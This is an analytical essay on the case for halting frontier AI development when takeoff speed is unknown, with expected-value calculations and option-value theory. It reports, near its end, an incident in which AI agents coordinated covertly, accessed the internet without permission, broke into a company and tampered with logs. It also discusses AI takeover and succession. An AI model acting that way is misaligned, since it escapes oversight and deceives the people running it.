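# The precautionary case for halting AI when takeoff speed is unknown

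## What is the argument for halting AI under uncertainty?

The precautionary case for halting AI is that humanity should stop building more powerful systems before anyone knows whether the next ones would be dangerous. Supporters argue that a mistaken halt would delay progress by some years, after which development could resume, while a mistaken decision to continue may leave nobody to correct it. They conclude that ignorance about AI, including how quickly it will improve, is a reason to stop. Most of the dispute is about whether humanity could recover from the first mistake but not the second.

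Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, currently the models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on very large numbers of specialised chips. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching skilled humans to far exceeding them, which might take decades or weeks. Someone could be sure that AI will soon match skilled humans and still have no idea how fast takeoff will be. A catastrophe, in this debate, is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control caused by AI. A halt is an enforced stop to training more capable frontier AI, worldwide unless stated otherwise, which governments would lift once a stated condition held. People could keep using existing systems during a halt.

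### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Continuing to train more capable AI may cause a catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe is permanent.
3. A halt costs only delay: the benefits of more capable AI arrive later, and development can resume.
4. Nobody can tell in advance how fast takeoff will be, so nobody can count on a warning that leaves time to stop.
5. Therefore humanity should halt now, and resume only when there is good reason to think that continuing is safe.

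Premise 1 is a fairly weak claim. Supporters need only think catastrophe likely enough that a sensible person would take it seriously. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he said that the median AI researcher in an AI Impacts survey sees "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if people keep building it. This is a loose spoken summary from someone with a position to defend, but most supporters would make the same argument at 5%. It is less clear whether they could still make it at one in a million.

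Premise 2 is true by definition for extinction. It is less clearly true for loss of control, because people have sometimes won back control from rulers who seemed unshakeable. Supporters therefore have to add that nobody could do this against an opponent far more capable than any human. Premise 3 makes two separate claims, that development can restart and that nothing terrible happens during the halt.

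Premise 4 is meant to rule out the compromise of continuing AI development until something goes wrong and stopping then. That plan might work if takeoff lasts ten years, but if it lasts a few weeks, the first clear sign of danger may come too late for anyone to act on it.

Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion also depends on a rule for choosing when the facts are uncertain. Some supporters compare expected values, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Others appeal to a precautionary principle, which allows or requires action against a grave threat before anyone has proved that the threat exists. The two rules can lead to different conclusions, so a reader who accepts one version of the case may reasonably reject the other.

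### Who has made the argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, 2023) makes an early version of this argument. It says the benefits of AI could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, but they are not. It adds, "Since extinction is forever, a far more cautious approach is required." Its example of a negligible risk is less than 0.001% per century, or one in 100,000. If the risk is estimated at 10%, it would have to fall roughly ten-thousandfold to reach that level. The paper also responds to supporters of rapid development that even if humanity would lose a galaxy it might have settled with each year of delay, it would lose all of them by going extinct.

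Hendrycks and his co-authors also hold a form of premise 4. They compare an AI catastrophe to a gas leak in a rocket, where there may be very little time to act after noticing the danger. They recommend slow and careful development, which is not quite a halt. In practice the difference may be small. A developer who had to show a risk below one in 100,000 before proceeding would probably have to stop, because it is hard to see how anyone could show that today.

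*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) explicitly calls for a halt. Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He argues that (1) superhuman general-purpose systems may be only a few years off; (2) they carry risks up to and including extinction; (3) weaker systems can supply nearly all the benefits people want; (4) anything that only superhuman systems could supply can wait; (5) the risks of weaker systems are manageable; and (6) a halt is feasible. On the fourth step, he describes an asymmetry between waiting and building. He writes that "we can always choose, as a species, to develop them later", but that once such systems exist there is very unlikely to be any going back.

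He proposed an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one model, and a limit on how fast the model runs. The reference point was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which took about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Developers have since built models far more capable than GPT-4, so a halt today would need a different limit.

Two details in Aguirre's essay complicate the simple version of the argument. He says that nobody knows when expert-level AI will arrive, but he thinks the step from expert level to highly superhuman is very likely a short one. His case therefore depends on expecting a fast takeoff as well as on not knowing the speed. He also writes that humanity should not build such systems, "Not now, perhaps not ever." Anyone who thinks a halt would probably be permanent needs a different defence of premise 3, because a permanent halt is not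 a delay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the stronger claim, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A person who is confident of that hardly needs an argument from uncertainty, but uncertainty still plays a narrower role in their case. In an online companion to the book, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they concede that emergency shutdown switches in chips and datacentres would not solve the problem on their own, partly because "we may get no warning shots".

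Most of that companion text defends premise 3. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban on advanced AI research could leave chatbots and self-driving cars in place, with exceptions for medical AI under adequate oversight, and that most people would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often. They think regulatory delay can be harmful, and that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by holding back good drugs than it saves by keeping out bad ones. But they argue that AI is a rare case in which delay is worth the harm.

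The most widely signed version of the argument is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Signatories at its launch on 22 October 2025 included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement has since drawn more than 71,000 signatures. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) summarises the institute's own US poll, in which 64% agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety and 5% supported unregulated development. Because the institute organised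 the statement, its poll is weak evidence of what voters would give up for a ban.

The 2025 statement is narrower than the same institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, reads it as leaving ordinary AI work alone and forbidding only what might plausibly produce superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed it, said that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

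A prohibition on superintelligence is narrower than a halt to frontier training, at least on paper. How much narrower depends on takeoff speed. If many visible steps separate today's models from superintelligence, regulators can let development continue and stop it near the end. If nobody knows how many steps there are, regulators must either stop development much earlier or risk stopping it too late.

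### The four outcomes, and who disputes them

Supporters often picture the choice as a table with two actions and two possible states of the world.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Catastrophe avoided; development resumes later | Benefits arrive late |
| **Continue** | Catastrophe, with no second attempt | Benefits arrive on time |

If we compare only the worst outcome in each row, the halt is the better choice, because late benefits are better than extinction. Weighing the outcomes would require probabilities, which the table doesn't include. The table also omits the plan of continuing and stopping at the first sign of trouble. Supporters of the halt leave that row out because of premise 4, so anyone who thinks takeoff will be slow can reasonably ask to include it.

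Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes the lower left cell. He thinks the risks of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", as TVW quotes him. If he is right, the upper right cell is worse than it looks, because a body with the power to enforce a halt could become a means of centralised control.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to the columns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, which would change what belongs in the lower left cell. He also disputes the upper row, arguing that a halt might not avert the danger because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A halt would also forgo large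 benefits, with medicine first on his list. Anthropic sells frontier AI, which is a reason to treat his conclusion with care but does not refute his arguments.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, criticised the upper row in his reply to the 2025 Statement. He argued that without global coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that preventing this would require something like a worldwide organisation with unchecked power. Mowshowitz answered that these are not the only two choices, and another respondent pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power like that.

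Ball's more specific worry seems harder to dismiss. He said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but the "until proven safe" clause troubled him because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. If the ban covers the research that would establish safety, the words "development resumes later" no longer belong in the upper left cell.

### Worldwide, national and voluntary halts

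"Halt" is a single action in the table, but people use the word for at least three. A worldwide halt binds every country able to train frontier models. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former UK minister, argued for an international moratorium of this kind, citing Cold War arms control and the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can reach such agreements. His proposal concerns superintelligence specifically, so it is narrower than a stop to all frontier training.

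A halt by one country binds only the developers within its government's reach. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose such a halt in the United States. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain first prohibit superintelligence on its own soil, then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

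A company that pauses voluntarily binds only itself, and only for as long as it chooses. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was a precaution and did not follow a security incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are seldom more than a few months apart. Voluntary pauses are therefore limited, because a firm that paused for a year would no longer be among the leaders and its caution would no longer shape what they built. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in early 2026 that he would favour a pause if other companies and countries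 joined.

The table describes only a worldwide halt. If only one country or company stops, others go on training, so the danger persists and whoever stopped loses ground to them. Premise 3 is then false, because the halt has a downside besides delay. Supporters of national bans would reply that some country has to go first.

### The position in late 2026

By the end of 2026 people inside the laboratories were calling for a slowdown, though few wanted a halt. On 30 November Amodei proposed that US law should pace frontier development, but he described a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He did want the government to have the power to halt development temporarily on safety grounds, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence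 becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Earlier that month Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, and Sanders responded by calling again for a pause. President Trump rejected the executives' appeals, saying in September that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes this to his view of AI as a contest with China. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he said that the United States opposed any attempt to restrict "superintelligence", his name for AI in general, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). His administration relies on a voluntary accord with six companies, which agreed on 3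 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections have made binding safety legislation more likely, though the proposals with industry support stop well short of a halt.

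## How does the expected-value calculation work?

Supporters of a halt add probabilities to the table of four outcomes, which turns their case into a single inequality. Most critics of the calculation dispute one term of that inequality.

### The condition

The inequality has four terms. p is the probability of catastrophe if development continues without a halt, and q is the probability if people build advanced AI after a halt. V is the value of a good future, in which people have advanced AI and remain in control of it. D is the value the world loses because the good future starts later. Assume for now that a catastrophe has a value of zero.

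If development continues, the good future arrives with probability 1 − p, so continuing has an expected value of (1 − p)V. After a halt the good future arrives with probability 1 − q, but the delay costs D, so halting has an expected value of (1 − q)V − D. The halt is therefore better when

(p − q)V > D

Dividing by V gives p − q > D/V, so the halt has to cut the risk by more than the fraction of the good future lost to the delay.

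The case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce p, not just on how large p is. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% and expects it to stay there after a halt has no reason to halt on this calculation, but someone who puts it at 3% has a good reason if a short halt would bring it down to 1%. Much therefore depends on what people would learn in the extra time.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how a pause changes the chance of survival. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start of takeoff removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard, which would raise a 50% chance of survival to about 56%. If developers spend the month using their research chips for safety work, they learn about twice as fast and the chance rises to about 65%. If they use all their chips to run existing models, they learn at half the usual speed. A month's pause helps less the later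 it starts, and one that starts after 15 to 17 months does harm, because the model already in use is dangerous and little future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. If safety research achieved nothing, even an early pause would only prolong exposure to existing systems. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody knows.

### A worked example from 2024

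In 2024 a supporter of the PauseAI movement posted an expected-value calculation on the online forum LessWrong. It compares building superintelligence by 2034 with delaying it until 2100. The author measures each outcome in dollars, relative to a future in which AI never exceeds human intelligence.

| | Built by 2034 | Built by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it goes well | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes well | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> − 10<sup>24</sup> |
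| Value if it goes badly | −10<sup>18</sup> | −10<sup>18</sup> |
| Expected value | about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> dollars is the combined GDP of a trillion present-day Earths. The loss of 10<sup>18</sup> is a trillion future human lives valued at a million dollars each. The penalty of 10<sup>24</sup> is for 66 more years of cancer, old age and other suffering that advanced AI might have prevented.

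In the inequality, p is 0.5, q is 0.3, V is 10<sup>26</sup> and D is 10<sup>24</sup>. The left side is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is twenty times D. Treating a catastrophe as worth zero barely changes the answer, because the trillion lost lives are worth a hundred million times less than V.

The result comes from two choices, a delay penalty of 1% of V and a safety gain of 20 percentage points. The author doubts that any reasonable numbers would reverse the conclusion, which is too strong a claim given how much depends on those two values.

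The author's penalty for delay looks generous to opponents of a halt. At a million dollars a life, everyone now alive is worth less than 10<sup>16</sup> dollars, and the penalty is more than a hundred million times that amount.

The estimate of the safety gain has much less support. The author asks readers who agree that time helps safety research to add 20 points or more to their own probability of success by 2034. But the post is addressed to anyone who puts the risk at 5% or higher, and a reader who starts from a 95% chance of success cannot add 20 points. For a halt to be worthwhile to that reader, it would have to cut the risk by more than a fifth, from 5% to below 4%. That may well be achievable, but the post needs to argue for it.

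In the next table, only the gain differs from the author's numbers. Values are in units of 10<sup>24</sup> dollars, and building by 2034 is worth 50. The last column shows how likely an unrelated catastrophe before 2100 would have to be to cancel the advantage of waiting.

| Safety gain from waiting | Expected value of waiting | Advantage over 2034 | Unrelated catastrophe that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
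| 20 points | 69.3 | +19.3 | 28% |
| 5 points | 54.5 | +4.5 | 8% |
| 1 point | 50.5 | +0.5 | 1% |
| 0.5 points | 50.0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0 points | 49.5 | −0.5 | none needed |

The threshold is about half a point because the author subtracts the delay penalty only from futures that go well. The inequality subtracts it from every future, which raises the threshold to one point. Either way, a supporter of a halt needs to expect only a small gain, since one point over 66 years is about 0.015 points a year. Someone could still expect less than that, either because they share Dean Ball's worry that a ban would cover the research needed to prove safety, or because they think researchers can learn to control very capable systems only by working on systems nearly as capable.

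The author's baseline defines a future without superintelligence as worth zero, so a permanent halt would also be worth zero. On these numbers, going ahead with even a one-in-a-million chance of success would be better. The calculation therefore supports only a temporary halt.

### Why the cost of delay looks so small

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known argument that D is tiny beside V. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10<sup>13</sup> stars and could support ten billion people around each. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers built around stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

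Bostrom acknowledges that this seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible, but he argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

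If a settled future lasts a billion years and each year is worth about the same, a delay costs a fraction of V equal to its length in years divided by a billion. A 10-million-year delay would therefore cost 1% of V. The 66-year delay in the LessWrong calculation would cost less than a ten-millionth of V, but that calculation allowed about 150,000 times as much.

Writers often use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would destroy, but the reference entry *Astronomical waste* explains that the phrase properly refers to the value lost through delay. In the inequality this loss is D, which Bostrom thinks people should be willing to accept.

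Bostrom's result depends on adding up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, without giving less weight to later people. He says that the conclusion still holds if the future is discounted slightly, but not if it is discounted much more. If goods lose 1% of their value for each year of delay, a 66-year delay loses about 48% of V, and a gain of 20 points no longer outweighs the loss. Bostrom notes that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total well-being, usually reject such discounting. His answer is less one-sided for people who count only those already alive, because many people alive now would die during the delay. Some people who accept all of his assumptions still doubt that quantities this large should decide what anyone does.

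V may also be much smaller than the best outcome imaginable. In an illustrative calculation, Forethought's *Better Futures* supposes that eliminating the risk of not surviving would make survival 20 percentage points more likely, but that the future would be only 10% as good as it could be. The gain is then 2% of the best feasible value. If V in the LessWrong calculation were ten times smaller and D stayed the same, the halt would pass by a factor of two instead of twenty. Bostrom's result would not change, because in his version a delay loses a fixed fraction of V.

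Under the Forethought numbers, a halt might also do good that the inequality omits. If survival is 80% likely, raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value would add 8% of that best value in expectation, four times as much as eliminating extinction would. Nobody knows whether people would use a halt to improve the future in this way.

### Is a world without superintelligence safe?

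The calculation so far assumes that the years of a halt would be slow but safe. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that civilisation might collapse permanently during the delay. The author replied that they mainly expected the world to keep improving until 2100, and doubted that allowing for other disasters would change the conclusion.

With a 20-point gain the author is probably right, since the chance of an unrelated catastrophe before 2100 would have to reach 28%, or about half a percentage point a year, to cancel the advantage. With a one-point gain, a 1% chance over the whole period would be enough. Background risk, the chance of catastrophe from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, therefore matters a good deal to the argument that even a small improvement in safety would justify a halt. Bostrom's argument concerns existential risk of every kind, so it supports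 a halt only if the halt lowers the total.

Background risk counts against a halt only to the extent that advanced AI would have reduced it. If nuclear war is just as likely with superintelligence as without it, that risk roughly cancels out of the comparison. Opponents of a halt who cite background risk therefore have to argue that good AI would make the world safer from other threats, perhaps by producing vaccines quickly or making war less likely. Many people who expect great benefits from AI believe this.

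If waiting does reduce overall risk, the calculation also gives a rough rule for when to end a halt. The halt should continue as long as another year reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in background risk. If waiting removes 0.3 percentage points of AI risk a year and background risk is 0.1 points a year, the halt should continue. If safety research later slows until waiting removes only 0.05 points a year, the halt should end, even if AI is still dangerous. Forecasters disagree widely about how large the background risk is.

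### Is a future run by AIs worthless?

The inequality also gives a catastrophe a value of zero. That seems reasonable if the catastrophe leaves an empty planet, but AIs that had taken control from humanity might go on to build a civilisation of their own. Let k be the value of that civilisation as a fraction of V. The condition for a halt becomes

(p − q)(1 − k)V > D

When k is zero, this is the original inequality, and when k is one, the left side is zero, so any costly delay is a mistake. If a delay costs 1% of V, k would have to exceed 95% to reverse the conclusion when the safety gain is 20 points, and 50% when the gain is two points.

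In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that k may well be close to one. By "unaligned" he means AIs that do not share human preferences. Total utilitarians want the universe to contain as much well-being as possible, and in principle they do not favour human well-being over any other kind. Barnett was writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users often cite Bostrom's paper. He thinks they misapply it to AI by confusing the end of all civilisation with the replacement of one kind of life by another.

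An AI civilisation might be worth less if its members were not conscious, but Barnett doubts that this would be the case. He points out that many people think both octopuses and humans are conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. Prominent theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and AIs could process information in the same way. Even an AI with an odd goal, such as making paperclips, might feel satisfaction at achieving it, much as a person does on buying a luxury watch.

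A future run by unaligned AIs might also be worth less because humans, or AIs that shared their preferences, would be more likely to create happy beings on purpose. Barnett finds this argument weak too. Few people are total utilitarians, and many want to leave nature alone even where a utilitarian would want to build on it. He expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. AIs that learned from human writing would pick up many human moral concepts, and might turn out to be more utilitarian than humans.

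Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, delaying AI to improve alignment has unclear value and is plausibly neutral. He thinks a delay is clearly good only for someone who values the human species for its own sake, a view he rejects as a form of discrimination. But he thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, and he generally supports alignment research for their sake. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he compares giving AIs some control of the future with giving it to human children who may not share their parents' values.

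*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes growing support for the idea that AIs should succeed humanity. Some advocates explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction. At the extreme, a 2015 project tried to found a religion around an AI godhead.

Most supporters of a halt expect k to be low. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a takeover by misaligned AIs would probably make the future much less good even if it did not kill everyone. Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks people are too quick to picture AIs as humanity's children. He wrote that it is just as realistic to imagine "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe" and maximising some equivalent of profit.

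In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reader named Ryan, who works on AI safety, argued that Barnett was wrong about where value would come from. Ryan expects nearly all of it to come from people who deliberately try to create good lives, and very little as a by-product of economic activity. Those people could be a minority and still matter most, because others would compete for things like land on Earth and sell computing power cheaply. He also expects thoughtful humans, after long reflection, to agree more with one another than with AIs. Even two civilisations that both wanted good experiences might differ by a factor of a hundred in how much they achieved with the same computing power, judged by either one's standards.

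Barnett answered that happiness counts equally whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons. Ryan replied that ten billion selfish humans would be very few compared with the population deliberate altruists could create. Barnett suggested that, by the same reasoning, a few very rich humans might be worth less than a vast number of AIs. It isn't obvious who is right, because that depends on what AIs would want, and nobody has much evidence about that.

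Another commenter, Rohin, who works on AI alignment, offered a toy model with a million possible sets of values, of which you hold one. If humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, AIs that share human values give yours a weight of one in a thousand. Unaligned AIs draw their values at random from the million, so the expected weight on yours is one in a million. On those numbers, k is about 0.001 by your own standards, and Barnett's objection barely changes the inequality. Barnett replied that the draw would not be random, because caring about conscious experience is a simple idea that many kinds of mind might reach independently. He added that human values also change between generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin thought that pleasure, pain and empathy help explain why any humans are utilitarians, and that the full explanation probably applies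 less well to AIs.

Barnett has a good case against setting k at exactly zero. His stronger conclusion depends on k being close to one on average, and he supports this mainly by pointing to uncertainty in both directions, since an AI civilisation might be worth much less than a human one or much more. But humans who kept control could later hand power to AIs if they came to think AIs would do better. Ryan made a version of this point, that people can always create AIs with the values they want later. AIs that had seized power might never give it back. This reply is weaker if people would never hand over power, and Barnett's low expectations of human altruism give some reason to think they would not.

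## Does not knowing how fast takeoff will be favour halting early?

The calculation so far compares a halt with no halt, and leaves out the plan of continuing until signs of danger appear and halting then. Premise 4 is meant to rule out this plan because the signs may come too late. Whether it succeeds depends on how likely a warning is and how much an early halt would achieve.

### Halting now or waiting for a warning

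Let w be the chance that takeoff gives no usable warning. A warning is usable only if the people in charge believe it and governments can then enforce a halt before the danger arrives. So w can be high even if takeoff lasts for years, because governments may take longer than that to agree on a halt.

People may also disagree about what counts as a warning. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to work separately on tests of hacking skill. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. No government halted frontier training in response.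 Some people would say the incident was too small to justify a halt, and others that it was the first test of a plan to wait for warnings and the plan failed.

Write E for the net gain from halting now, which is the fall in the chance of catastrophe minus the cost of delay as a fraction of V. Write L for the net gain from halting after a warning. Someone who waits gets L with probability 1 − w. With probability w there is no usable warning, nobody halts, and the gain is zero. Halting now is therefore better when

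E > (1 − w)L

Suppose that a halt now would cut the risk by 0.10 and have downsides equal to 0.04, so E is 0.06. A halt after a warning would cut the risk by 0.12 and have downsides equal to 0.01, so L is 0.11. The late halt cuts the risk more because researchers would have more capable systems to study, and its downsides are smaller because it is shorter. Halting now is better if 1 − w is below 0.06/0.11, which means w is above about 0.45.

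The next table keeps L at 0.11 and changes only the net gain from halting now.

| Net gain from halting now | Halting now is better if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0 or less | never |

Anyone who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument that a few decades of delay lose almost nothing compared with V would set the costs lower than the example does. If both costs are zero, E is 0.10 and L is 0.12, and halting now is better when w is above about 0.17. The threshold is higher for people who discount the future or expect a halt itself to do harm.

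Being unsure about w does not change the calculation, because only its average matters. Someone who thinks w is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should choose as if it were 0.5. In the example they would halt now, but only by 0.06 to 0.055, and a slightly smaller early gain would reverse the choice. Not knowing how fast takeoff will be is therefore a weak argument for halting on its own. It might justify a w of around one half, but a supporter of a halt still has to show that halting now is worth something.

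The bottom row of the table shows this most clearly. If a halt now would achieve nothing, there is no reason for it even when w is 1, because halting and waiting both leave the risk unchanged. A halt does not slow down the takeoff that follows it. If takeoff would come without warning today, it may also come without warning after a ten-year halt, and the halt helps only if people use the time to make AI safer or get better at detecting danger.

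### The value of keeping a choice open

The strongest theoretical support for halting early comes from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), studied irreversible choices, such as flooding a valley to build a dam. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should require a larger expected benefit from the irreversible option than a simple comparison of averages would suggest.

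Suppose that a dam would be worth 10 more than the valley it floods if the valley is ordinary, and 8 less if the valley contains something irreplaceable. The two cases are equally likely. Building now has an expected value of 1, so a planner who looks only at averages will build. Now suppose a survey would settle the question within a year, and a year's delay costs 1. A planner who waits will build only if the valley is ordinary, so waiting has an expected value of half of 10, minus 1 for the delay, or 4. The planner does better by waiting because of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

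Supporters of a halt can compare superintelligence to the dam, because they think people could not go back once they had built it. But the planner in the example learns about the valley without building anything. It isn't obvious that people could learn how dangerous advanced AI is, or how fast it would improve, without building it.

Economists who have applied these ideas to AI reach different conclusions depending on how they assume people learn about its harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a society that learns over time about the risks of a powerful new technology, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage could be large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial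 Intelligence Adoption* (2025), finds that learning about harms by using AI generally favours faster adoption, because problems come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it.

Both papers are about how quickly to adopt AI, whereas a halt is about whether to train more capable systems. Gans's argument still seems to apply to small steps that people can reverse. It gives little support to a step that might cause a catastrophe, since nobody would be left to use what they had learned. Someone who expects many small steps before superintelligence should therefore find Gans more persuasive than someone who expects a single jump.

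A regulator might not know how people will learn about a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that does best when the learning process is the worst possible one for the regulator. They find that a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experimentation are enough. The rule barely distorts the developer's decision about when to stop. The developer in their model is keener on the technology than the regulator is, so if it learns enough bad news to want to stop, the regulator will want to stop too. The quota limits the damage if the developer learns nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that a later paper by the same two economists recommends a speed limit that adapts over time.

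A halt is a quota of zero on further training, and the theory doesn't require a quota that low. But a quota protects people only if the dangerous step lies beyond it, and someone who has no idea how many steps remain before superintelligence can't be sure that any quota above zero is safe.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed case for waiting for evidence. In one of its models, researchers have a finished system whose chance of causing a catastrophe is one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely at first. They test the system each time their work cuts the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its remaining risk. The best plan depends on the test results. The researchers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing.

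These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at telling moderately dangerous ones apart. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so researchers learn very little from a single pass about which one they have. Bostrom also says that testing is valuable only if decision-makers act on the results. He assumes in his model that the system stays contained while people test it. But Chan and his co-authors point out that companies first use their most capable systems internally, so a dangerous system might be doing research for its developer before anybody decides whether to launch it.

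Option value can also count against a halt, because a very long one may remove the chance to resume, just as continuing may remove the chance to stop. When both choices might be irreversible, Arrow and Fisher's result isn't enough to choose between them. The choice depends on how likely each loss is and how bad it would be.

### How likely is a takeoff without warning?

The best-known measure of recent progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. According to Chan and colleagues, if the faster trend continued, AI systems would by mid-2028 complete tasks that take experts several months.

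METR's measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models reached in spring 2026. In March, METR also corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A more basic limitation is that the worry about takeoff concerns a sudden steepening of the trend. Forecasters can extrapolate a steady doubling time, even a short one, which gives them some warning.

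It might steepen if AI systems took over AI research. Anthropic reports that AI did about 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. It used its own models to make the ratings. The Chan paper, written by 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, discusses what would happen if AI did all of this work. It defines an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

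In their account, each improvement in software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find the next improvement. But ideas also become harder to find. Economists describe the balance with a number, r, for the returns to research effort. If r is above 1 and nothing else gets in the way, progress keeps accelerating, and if r is below 1 it fades. Studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges for two of the areas extend below 1, in one case down to 0.38.

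Chan and his co-authors then work out how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. On their average estimates, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

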